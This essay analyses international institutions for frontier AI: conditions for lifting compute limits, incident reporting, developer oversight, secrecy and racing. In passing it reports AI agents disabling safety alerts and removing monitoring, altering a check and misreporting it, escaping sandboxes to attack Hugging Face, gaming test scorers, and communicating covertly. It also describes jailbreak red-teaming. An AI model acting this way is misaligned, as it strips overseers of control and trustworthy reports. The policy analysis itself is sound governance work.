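Any agreement that limits AI development also needs a way to decide when the limits can be lifted. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop, Finke (2026) looks for conditions under which governments could gradually raise a limit on training compute. Arms-control and environmental treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight cases, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that they mainly deal with a country that wants to leave early. None sets out a test for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose.

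If governments imposed the limit because of misuse, they would want to know whether hostile people could still get dangerous help from a more capable model. Testers can check this by attacking the model. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers to ten questions. They often succeeded on individual questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found methods within five days that worked on all ten. The rule of three does not apply here, because attackers search for a weakness instead of sampling at random. But a failed defence leaves clear evidence, and testers can repeat the attack after each repair.

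Evidence of safety can also come from outside the model. If laboratories everywhere screened DNA orders and hospitals could contain a new disease quickly, governments might accept a model with more knowledge of biology, even if some users could still trick it.

Institutions concerned about loss of control need evidence about what the model itself would do. Finke discusses one candidate from interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Researchers would identify all the distinct concepts, or "features", in a model's processing and show that together they explain its outputs. A more ambitious candidate is a mathematical proof that a system meets stated safety requirements. Both would still count as evidence if the model could recognise tests, because neither relies on how it behaves during them. Neither is available for frontier models, and Finke notes that many developers treat provable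 safety as out of reach.

If the worry is misuse by states, a record of compliance can justify lighter treatment. Once the IAEA has drawn its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, it can reduce some inspections there. A record of compliance doesn't justify relaxing limits meant to prevent loss of control. If every country obeyed a limit on training for ten years, governments would know that the limit had worked, but they would have learned very little about systems above it, because nobody would have built any.

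The same difficulty affects a rule that would lift limits after a period without AI accidents. Finke points out that safe experience under the limits may not predict what happens without them, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose. Finke rates each type of condition for verifiability and for accuracy, meaning how well it would track the real danger.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
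|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium |

The most accurate condition in the table is also the hardest to verify. Finke would prioritize accuracy, assuming that governments willing to sign such an agreement would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war. The table's "high" rating for verifying an absence of incidents seems too optimistic after July 2026, when a company under attack did not know for days that another company's agents were responsible.

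Finke's solution is to impose limits first and settle the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

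The deadline suits misuse by states better than loss of control. Rivals may sign more readily if they can reconsider after five years, and by then each can judge whether the others have kept their promises. But if scientists still could not show that more powerful systems were safe, the deadline would not make those systems safer. The limits could still end if governments failed to agree, so the burden of proof would fall on those that wanted to keep them. MIRI's draft puts the burden on those who want to build more powerful systems, but the resulting halt could last for decades if evidence of safety never came.

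## AI developers as suspects or as partners

Most evidence about a frontier model's safety comes from the company that built it, which chooses the training methods, runs most of the tests and keeps the logs. A regulator can treat the company as a partner that also wants to prevent accidents, or as a suspect that may hide them.

The danger an institution targets does not determine whether it should treat AI developers as suspects or as partners. To catch criminals, it needs developers to report suspicious customers, but to find secret state projects, it has to be wary of any developer that works closely with a government. Loss of control seems to favour partnership, since nobody at a company wants its agents to escape, though a company that fears an accident can still rush out a model because a competitor is about to release one.

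### What aviation and nuclear power learned about candour

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

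The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

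The nuclear industry missed a similar warning. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They caught the mistake in time, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made the same mistake in 1979. About half of that reactor's core melted.

American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to watch how a plant runs. The institute gives each plant a confidential grade, which affects its owner's insurance costs. The companies cooperate because one meltdown could turn the public against all of them. Even so, the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The plant's managers made serious changes only after the government regulator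 shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

Supporters of partnership can find the same pattern at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs in May 2026 that never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. A good reporting scheme might have passed those warnings to the leaders and to other developers.

Some near misses are invisible from outside the company. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese article that draws largely on reporting by The Information, describes two that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October. Outsiders would probably never have heard of either otherwise. In one, GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. It interpreted the instruction as covering automatic safety alerts and switched them off. In the other, GPT-6 Astra removed part of a monitoring system, altered the test that checked for that part and gave a user an inaccurate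 account of what it had done.

### Reasons for suspicion

A developer that delays a model to investigate a bad test result may lose customers and investors to a rival, but if it hides the result, outsiders may never find out. According to Huxiu, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in October that the company could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate.

Developers also decide how much outside evaluators see. In a September letter to Altman, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, questioned the limits OpenAI had placed on the Hugging Face investigation. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal asked whether METR and Redwood had received that evidence.

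Developers don't always notice failures first. Hugging Face spotted the July attack before OpenAI did. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, identified a separate incident, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office.

Aviation also shows the risk of treating a manufacturer as a partner. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, reasoning that they knew the aircraft best. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that it had deceived FAA officials about the flight-control software involved, a deception that confidential reporting by pilots had not prevented.

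A coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. The signatories, who include Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency extends "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

Defenders of partnership reply that hostile oversight leads developers to hide problems. If every bad result could end up in a lawsuit, lawyers would tell engineers to write less down, and managers would order fewer tests. In his letter, Senator Blumenthal cited OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models and asked why the company had released it. Another developer might conclude from this that it should publish less.

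But the senator's question was fair, and a rule that protected companies from such questions would defeat the purpose of disclosure. The reply also depends on silence being safe. Pilots know that investigators will recover the flight recorders after a crash, so they have little to gain by hiding a serious problem. AI companies will have a similar reason to be candid only if regulators can obtain the logs without their help.

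### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

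OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company insists the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details or linked the decision to METR.

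The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI explained the dismissal only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was the job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email, using access the company had granted for recruiting and had not removed when asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers deny leaking concerns about Astra to the press and say they fear OpenAI will use the affair to restrict outside auditors.

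The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in discipline, because a company that cannot trust its staff with secrets will be reluctant to show those secrets to evaluators. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who deal with METR now have reason to say less.

NASA's scheme would not have solved this problem. It shields pilots from the regulator, but here the employer imposed the penalty. Anonymity is also impossible for someone whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions. An institution that relied on such contacts would need a written agreement on what staff may disclose and a rule against dismissing them for disclosing it. If a company claimed it had dismissed someone for another reason, a neutral tribunal could then examine the evidence.

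### The European investigations

The European Union began by cooperating with AI developers and has been growing more suspicious of them. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the law required it, according to Agence Europe. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

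Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the replies. If the companies have broken the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

It is not clear that the companies have broken the Act, which exempts research and testing that developers carry out before they put a model on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption protects both companies, because their agents got out during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. One weakness in OpenAI's position is that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model it was already selling.

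If the lawyers are right, the EU can demand answers from a company about a model on sale but may have to rely on the company's goodwill if it loses control of an unreleased one. A law written mainly around products can leave that gap even if its drafters were thinking about loss of control.

Access alone would not make the AI Office independent. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that the office still depends partly on developers' own criteria for what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The paper calls for companies to disclose these choices in a common public format so that officials can compare them. The office also has a small staff. Before its new powers took effect in August, it had 140 employees, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

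### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have access to models and test them before release or internal use. Two Democrats and a Republican sponsor the bill. One of them, Sara Jacobs, says "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

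In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious bills. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, could require human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow. The rival FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave testing to independent organisations. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

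American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The inspectors work at the plant every day, can enter almost any area unannounced, and hear about small problems while staff are still discussing them. But they report to the government, which normally moves them after seven years to keep them from becoming too attached to one plant. This arrangement suits AI because regulators do not have to decide in advance whether developers are honest.

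A resident evaluator at OpenAI in May could have asked why agents in sealed sandboxes were leaving each other notes. But the agents were still in training and testing, so the evaluator would have needed access before deployment. The bill would repeat the EU's problem if it defined "deployment" too narrowly.

Finding enough good evaluators would be difficult, even though there are few companies to evaluate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It also warns about a framework that lets companies release a model if the government misses its testing deadline. Under that rule, a short-staffed regulator would approve models by default.

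### Can developers write the rules?

In the summer of 2026 the heads of the three leading Western developers, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, each published a plan for regulating themselves and their competitors. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models that are too dangerous.

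Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei proposed a federal agency like the FAA that could block a release. Hassabis preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages regulate themselves under government supervision. According to Huxiu, companies would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and formal requirements might follow. Altman's plan also called for independent tests and an American lead, but in October he told staff that he still favoured an international body like the IAEA. He also discussed merging the leading laboratories, and rejected letting one company become strong enough to stop the rest.

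OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. It would help independent evaluators examine safety practices inside companies and set up incident reporting. The companies have not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others.

The authority could become the AI industry's version of the nuclear institute. AI companies have a similar motive, since one firm's disaster could bring severe restrictions on them all. But the nuclear institute works alongside a government regulator that can close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom, and the United States has no comparable regulator for AI. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

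Anthropic's draft AI safety bill shows what can go wrong when a developer treated as a partner writes the rules. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Officials would have to foresee far more harm than the Hugging Face break-in is known to have caused. The draft would also let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

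That condition is too weak. A company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year, and every evaluator would know it. Credit-rating agencies, which the issuers of securities choose and pay, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible but agreed to revise part of the bill. The episode is evidence against leaving the rules to developers, even a developer that has built its reputation on safety. It is weaker evidence against consulting them, because regulators need their help to write useful tests. Developers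 should not decide how much risk the public must accept, who does the checking or who can stop a release.

### When a government protects its developer

An international body would usually have to reach a developer through the developer's government, which may have its own reasons for hiding an accident. The government may treat the company's success as a national interest, or the company may supply the armed forces.

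The Soviet Union both owned and regulated its reactors. Its designers learned in 1983 that lowering the control rods in Chernobyl-type reactors could briefly raise the power, but they neither fixed the fault nor made sure operators understood it. After the reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Runaway AI agents would leave no fallout, so other countries might learn of an escape only when someone found an intruding agent and traced its origin.

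Democracies protect their companies too. All three executives want the United States to lead, which would require other countries to trust American officials' reports on American firms. An order like the one that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June could also keep out an international inspector the company was willing to admit.

Peer review can work between rival states. In 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends reviewers to plants around the world, including state-owned ones. It can do this partly because it keeps its findings confidential and cannot close a plant. A similar body for AI would help governments that want to prevent accidents, but it would not help them find a secret weapons project.

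International aviation rules could serve as a model for investigating AI incidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country where it was built may take part. If AI agents from a Chinese company broke into a Brazilian bank, Brazil could lead, though it would still need China to hand over the logs. Even with access to the evidence, a government may protect its own companies and citizens. After a plane from Egypt's state-owned airline, EgyptAir, crashed off the American coast in 1999, Egypt let American investigators lead, then rejected their finding that a co-pilot's actions had caused the crash.

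### Rewarding reports and punishing concealment

A mixed design can make honesty the cheaper choice. Suppose reporting an accident would cost a company R in bad press, lawsuits and delays. If the company hides it, outsiders have a chance q of finding out, and discovery would cost P, including the fine. A company that cares only about money will report when:

R < q × P

Suppose an AI company with yearly sales of €20 billion has an accident, and the law lets regulators fine it 3% of sales, or €600 million, for hiding it. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected fine is €30 million. The company would stay silent if reporting would cost it €50 million. It would report if regulators cut that cost below €30 million by promising leniency, or if resident evaluators raised the chance of discovery to 20%, which would raise the expected fine to €120 million.

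Partnership lowers R and suspicion raises q and P, so the two approaches can support each other. But the formula assumes that the people deciding whether to report know what happened. OpenAI's leaders could not have reported a message board they had not heard of, however large the fine. An institution would therefore also have to require companies to pass warnings up to their leaders, and give employees another way to report if managers ignored those warnings. The AI Office already has a secure tool through which people who work with AI developers can report suspected violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

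Separating the people who collect incident reports from those who impose penalties would help, as it did in aviation, but AI reports would be much harder to keep anonymous. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could have written it. With only about five frontier developers, a detailed account of a model's escape would often identify the company, and perhaps the team, so developers would need a legal promise of leniency more than anonymity.

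The promise would also need limits. Under rules like aviation's, OpenAI could have reported the message board in May without penalty because it was an unintended near miss, but it could not have used a report to escape responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face in July. A company that knew about the message board and did not report it would face a heavier penalty for the break-in.

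## Keeping dangerous knowledge secret and sharing safety knowledge

When a developer reports an accident, the body that receives the report has to decide who else may read it. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a sandbox through a flaw in widely used software. Other developers, including those in rival countries, need to know quickly because their own agents might escape the same way. But a hacker who reads the report learns where the flaw is and that an AI agent can exploit it.

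Staff with a security mission limit what people learn by guarding model weights, classifying weapon designs and telling as few people as possible about unrepaired flaws. But a safety mission works better when every developer knows how the others have failed. TWA Flight 514, for example, hit a mountain after United had warned only its own pilots about the same mistake. In an institution with both missions, security and safety staff would often disagree about whether to keep a document secret or share it with everyone.

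### How safety research can help an attacker

Sharing reports of failures is the most obvious risk, but better methods of control can help attackers too. Developers want agents that stick to a task for hours, partly because one that strays from it may do something nobody asked for. A criminal using an agent to break into a bank wants the same reliability. Safety research can also make AI more capable generally. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They hoped this would help machines learn what people want, and the method later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT.

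AI models may also learn from published safety research. In July, some of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to fool the scorer of their hacking tests because of the published paper on those tests. Developers may train later models on text that describes today's monitors. Even an institution that ignored criminals would therefore want to keep some test designs off the internet.

Much safety knowledge is less sensitive. Other developers can learn from hearing that a training method rewarded cheating, or that nobody read an alert over a weekend, but a criminal gains little from it. In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Disclosing such a failure is embarrassing rather than dangerous, but a company could still hide it by calling it a security secret.

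Governments also protect commercial secrets at the expense of verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, until defectors exposed the programme. The convention had no inspectors, yet the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance because of concerns about proprietary information.

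### Helping rivals lock their nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began fitting them with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. A rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as a rogue American officer could, so American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962.

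The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies this and later decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). After the Cold War, American weapons scientists worked directly with their Russian counterparts on protecting warheads and nuclear material. But the United States did not give China PAL technology in the 1990s, partly for fear of revealing too much about its own weapons. After the September 11 attacks, the United States paid for fences, sensors and training to protect Pakistan's arsenal, but again withheld the locks. Pakistan also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

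Ding's explanation depends partly on the technology's complexity. A speech can convey the idea that weapons should have locks, but building a sophisticated lock into another country's warhead takes long contact between specialists, who have to trust each other enough to discuss the design without giving away other secrets. Governments cannot create that trust in an emergency if their scientists have never met.

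The United States and China have been losing such contacts. They opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. NTI helped hold unofficial talks between experts at the centre in July 2026.

The comparison with AI is weak because a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for spying or war. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that the United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own sake, but warns that technical help could also advance China's AI. It suggests that risk management procedures and incident reporting would be safer subjects for engagement.

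The other weakness is that American engineers had a working lock before anyone debated sharing it, whereas nobody has an equivalent for advanced AI. Governments would mostly exchange partial methods and accounts of failure, and sharing these widely is more valuable because no country already has a solution.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to decide what to publish about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Publishing the attacks carried little immediate risk because neither affected any system in use.

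The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptographic methods. The internet is moving to "post-quantum" methods, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, and trying to break them now could show which ones deserve confidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI treated their later discoveries very differently from their earlier ones. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies had told the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates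 of the discoveries.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

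It is unclear how far the companies complied. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. But *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) says Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped such work. The NSA is also considering broader rules, including security clearances for sensitive research and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Faisal adds that the NSA would get a first look at significant findings.

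Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, agrees in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, because the people who run affected systems need time to protect them. But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

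Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her point about containment is still good. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so another laboratory with a similar model could probably do the same. A pause is useful only for gaining time. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, but many organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer.

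Secrecy does unusually little harm in this case because a replacement already exists. The NSA could publicly urge organisations to switch on 2 December without explaining how to attack the old methods. A developer whose training has taught agents to break rules has no standard replacement to install, and would need to know in some detail how the same thing happened elsewhere.

Giving the NSA a first look would also be a poor model for an international body, because one country's code-breakers would learn about weaknesses before other countries could protect themselves. Other governments have reason to worry about this. The NSA once kept a flaw in Windows secret to use it for spying, then lost control of the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 attackers used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals, many of which had not yet installed Microsoft's fix.

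Secrecy could hide safety lessons too. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If any of those models had shown signs of escaping control, developers in other countries would have had no way to learn from it.

### Who should see the results of model tests?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body would keep its tests of new models secret by default. It could share summaries, but it would release details only if the Director-General considered this necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Oddly, MIRI cites the IAEA's regular and detailed reports on nuclear science as a precedent.

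The UN's scientific panel on AI argues for wider sharing because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to understand the danger. MIRI and the panel both worry about loss of control, so that worry alone does not determine how open an institution should be.

Their positions are easier to reconcile if we consider who would still be building advanced AI. Under MIRI's ban, almost nobody would be, and details about what makes a model capable would mainly help people who wanted to cheat. Under a licensing system, many teams would keep training new models, and secrecy by default would work badly because each team would need to know how the others' models had failed. Even a ban would leave existing models in use, and a fault that let one of them attack a hospital would be worth reporting although it posed no risk of human extinction.

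Rivals can also share information with each other without publishing it. Wasil and colleagues describe a commission under START I, the nuclear arms treaty, in which American and Soviet (later Russian) officials discussed problems confidentially and passed agreed outcomes to the relevant agencies in each country. A similar commission could let the United States and China compare test results, but a developer in France would learn nothing from it unless the two countries agreed to tell others.

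### Open models as a resource for safety research

Governments that fear misuse often want to stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models, but this can make safety research harder. A researcher who uses a model through its developer's website sees little more than its output. With the weights, the researcher can examine the model's internal processing, retrain it, and repeat another team's experiment on the same version. If developers stopped publishing weights, their own staff and the outsiders they chose to admit would do most of this work, and fewer people could check the companies' claims.

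Gomes argues more broadly that restrictions can undermine the safety they are meant to protect. People who lose access to open models may turn to unofficial copies or less regulated providers, where auditors can see less of what they do. Many would have few alternatives, because only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. Gomes prefers controls built into chips, and thinks that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more use visible than a simple restriction would.

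The evidence only partly supports this argument. Gomes points to chip smuggling and to a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both suggest that people get around restrictions, but neither shows the effect on safety research.

In one experiment that Gomes cites, retraining weakened the safeguards of both an open model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack on the closed model cost less than $0.20 and used a service that OpenAI sold to customers. Outside researchers can therefore find important faults without having the weights, if the developer gives them enough access. OpenAI could also change or withdraw its service after the discovery, whereas nobody can recall copies of Llama-2.

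A reasonable compromise would leave weaker models open and let approved researchers from any member country study the most dangerous ones in a secure computing centre, without taking copies. This would preserve much of the research, though the centre's operators could still refuse access to their critics.

### Sharing a fix without the exploit

An institution does not have to publish or withhold a whole report. It can ask which part other developers need to protect themselves.

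| Finding | What other developers need | What the institution could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escaped through a software flaw | A repair, or advice to disconnect the software | How to exploit the flaw, until most users have repaired it |
| A training method rewarded cheating | The method and the behaviour that followed | Very little |
| A monitor missed a harmful plan | The kind of plan it missed | The monitor's exact instructions, which models could find online |
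| A user got past a model's weapons safeguards | The general type of trick | The exact request and the model's answer |

Cryptographers have before now shared a fix without revealing the exploit it blocks. In 1974 IBM engineers who were designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful new attack. They strengthened the cipher against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the attack secret. Academics rediscovered it around 1990 and found that the cipher resisted it well, so banks using the cipher had been protected for years. But many people suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in the cipher because nobody would explain its design. A Chinese company that received an unexplained fix from an American agency would be at least as suspicious, so an international body would need engineers from several countries who could examine the exploit and vouch for the fix.

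If an institution publishes its secret findings after a delay, outsiders have to take them on trust only until then. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. The deadline pressures companies that would rather never admit the flaw. Ninety days would be too short for replacing encryption across the internet, and longer than necessary for a warning about a training method that criminals could not exploit.

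Tiered access gives some people more information or capability than others. In September OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An institution could handle incident reports similarly, publishing a summary, giving every frontier developer a technical version and sharing the exploit itself only with a small group of investigators. The hard part would be deciding who belongs in each group. If the US government excluded Chinese developers from the technical version, companies whose agents might be the next to escape would not get the warning.

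Rivals can also look for failures in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for misalignment and other faults that their own tests might have missed, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports. American and Chinese developers could do the same with models already on sale, without handing over weights or training methods. Testing unreleased models, like the one behind most of the July attack, would still require an inspector both sides trusted.

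## States that race recklessly without intending harm

Warnings about other developers' accidents help a government that would act on them, but a government in a race may already know the danger and go ahead anyway. Suppose engineers at a state laboratory report a one-in-ten chance that their next model will escape human control, and ask for three months to build better monitoring. The minister in charge expects a rival country to finish a similar model in two months, so training starts the next day without the monitoring.

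A state races recklessly when it cuts back on safety to stay ahead of a rival, knowing the danger but not wanting the harm. An inspector looking for misuse would find nobody at the laboratory who wanted to hurt anyone. A safety reviewer would find the danger, but could only repeat to the minister in charge what the engineers had already said. Peer review works when people want to fix a fault once they hear of it, but this minister has already heard of it and decided that losing the race would be worse.

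### Pressure as a cause of harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added "structure", meaning the incentives and competition that push people towards dangerous choices.

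One example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

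A national regulator can forbid every company to disable safety features, but no such authority stands above governments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents but thought the United States might need them if its adversaries were "operating at machine speed". If an official in a rival country reasoned the same way, both countries would end up with weapons that neither had wanted.

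If one government in a race became more careful, another might take the lead, and the danger would stay about the same. Rules therefore have to change the behaviour of several governments at once.

"Structure" covers more than reckless racing. For example, AI might make nuclear submarines easier to find, and a government that feared losing its own might strike first in a crisis, even though no AI system had failed and perhaps nobody had been reckless. In a race, however, somebody decides to skip a safety step, so an institution can hold that person or government responsible as well as try to reduce the pressure to race.

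### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. Their model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.
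- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, where s is its level of precaution, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

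Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Each cares only about winning safely. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning safely.

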